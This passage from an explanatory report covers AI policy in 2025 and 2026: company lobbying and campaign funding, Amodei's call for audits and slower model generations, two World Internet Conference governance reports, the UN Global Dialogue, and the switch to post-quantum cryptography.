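Companies have worked both for and against stricter rules. In 2024 Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed a Californian bill that would have required outside audits and made it easier for the state to sue over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then signed the weaker SB 53 a year later. New York's legislature voted for fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, but the final law cut this to $1 million after companies lobbied the governor. Other pressures may have contributed to both changes.

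Companies and their executives also fund campaigns. In 2025, investors including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the political group Leading the Future with more than $100 million. The group opposes most state regulation of AI. In 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group.

On 30 November 2026, several of these companies asked for limits on themselves. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls on Congress to require risk assessments, independent audits and outside evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block the training or release of a model. On the same day, Brockman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued for shared limits on how far AI's intelligence may exceed people's. Brockman may have changed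 his mind since 2025, or he may prefer one national rule to many state ones.

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture because large companies can absorb fixed costs that small ones can't. Fixed costs do burden small companies more. If audits cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.04% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion and 40% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. Lawmakers can avoid most of the problem by exempting small companies, as California and New York do, although a small company's model could also be dangerous.

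Amodei's proposals would restrict Anthropic too, and the company had just delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Amodei calling this delay "very substantial" when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A binding rule can solve this competitive problem. Congress had not passed one as of early December, though The Business Times thinks the Democrats' victories in the November elections have made that more likely.

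Governments can also press a company to be less careful. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it normally keeps for foreign adversaries, after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the label in court. Three months after the Pentagon's decision, the same government punished Anthropic again, this time for restricting its models too little. A company that expects such treatment may learn to please whichever official is most powerful rather than to reduce risk.

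### Two proposals for dividing the work

The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, has published two reports on who should do what in governing AI. Zeng Yi of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led both. In the first, dated November 2025, they give governments the main responsibility for making rules and place the United Nations at the centre. Companies would have to disclose information and accept audits, research institutions would test models independently, and arbitrators could settle international disputes with binding decisions. Treaties would back the most important rules.

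The second report, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), is more practical. It proposes assigning responsibility according to who actually controls a model or its uses, who has the relevant information and who can respond. A developer would answer for testing and safeguards, while a hospital using the model would answer for what it allowed the model to do. National systems could differ as long as countries could compare test results and warn each other about incidents.

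The 2026 approach is easier to start because it doesn't need a treaty. Its weakness is that a company's control over a technology is a good reason to give it duties, but not to give it a say over everyone else's safety. The 2025 report warned more directly that large companies could capture policy, but its plan depends on powerful states accepting UN decisions, and the United States has already refused to give international bodies authority over AI.

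The 2026 report also assesses 24 countries from public documents. Sixteen had reasonably stable arrangements for setting technical standards, but only five had them for controlling how companies deploy risky models, six for reporting incidents, and seven for sharing warnings across borders and rehearsing a joint response. Countries seem to have found it much easier to write standards than to build the capacity to intervene, though the sample was not random and public documents can make a country look better prepared than it is.

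In the cryptography case, most countries learned of the danger from a press release, which shows how much the missing arrangements matter. The report and the UN's new forum might not have covered the case, because both exclude military uses of AI, and intelligence agencies treated the findings as a national security matter.

That forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Governments, companies, academics and campaigners could take part. The General Assembly designed it for exchanging views, which its two chairs would summarise, so it could not create obligations for anybody. Governments are due to try to agree on shared priorities around the second meeting, in New York in 2027. The dialogue includes many countries that were absent from earlier international initiatives on AI. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite a UN finding that 118 of the UN's 193 members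 had taken no part in any of seven such initiatives.

### Which arrangements reach beyond the next release

Much of this activity concerns whether a company may release its next model, but some dangers can arise without a release. A rule that applied only at release would have missed the cryptographic weaknesses, which came from models that nobody outside the companies could use.

| Arrangement | Who can enforce it | Duties that continue beyond a release |
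|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments and White House accord | Nobody outside the companies | Monitoring and audits, if companies keep their word |
| EU code of practice | The European Commission, under the AI Act | Monitoring and incident reports throughout a model's use |
| State laws | State officials | Yearly reviews of safety frameworks in California; yearly audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| June order and export controls | The president's administration | None that the government has published |
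| Switch to post-quantum codes | The NSA, for national security systems only | Replacement of old codes by set dates |

California's law covers unreleased models by requiring large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any catastrophic risks they find in models they use internally. The EU's code also asks signatories to start assessing a model during development. Illinois's audits will take place every year, whether or not a company has a product to launch. They will give inspectors something to check long before any disaster, much as Finland's short licence did for nuclear waste.

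Amodei's most unusual proposal would slow development by making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor. A company that finishes a model every four months and immediately uses it to build the next would produce six generations in two years. The wait would reduce that to three or four. Evaluators would have more time with each model, but the proposal would need a law that covers every serious competitor, probably including those in China.

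The switch to new codes requires planning furthest ahead. A spy can copy encrypted files today and read them once the code is broken, so the cryptographer Michele Mosca recommends adding the years that information must stay secret to the years the switch will take. If a hospital must protect its records for 30 years and needs five years to change its systems, the old code has to remain secure for 35. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own deadline for the switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Gongora, whose university colleague is developing a competing product, finds that many other organisations accept the danger but ask whether they can wait a few more years.
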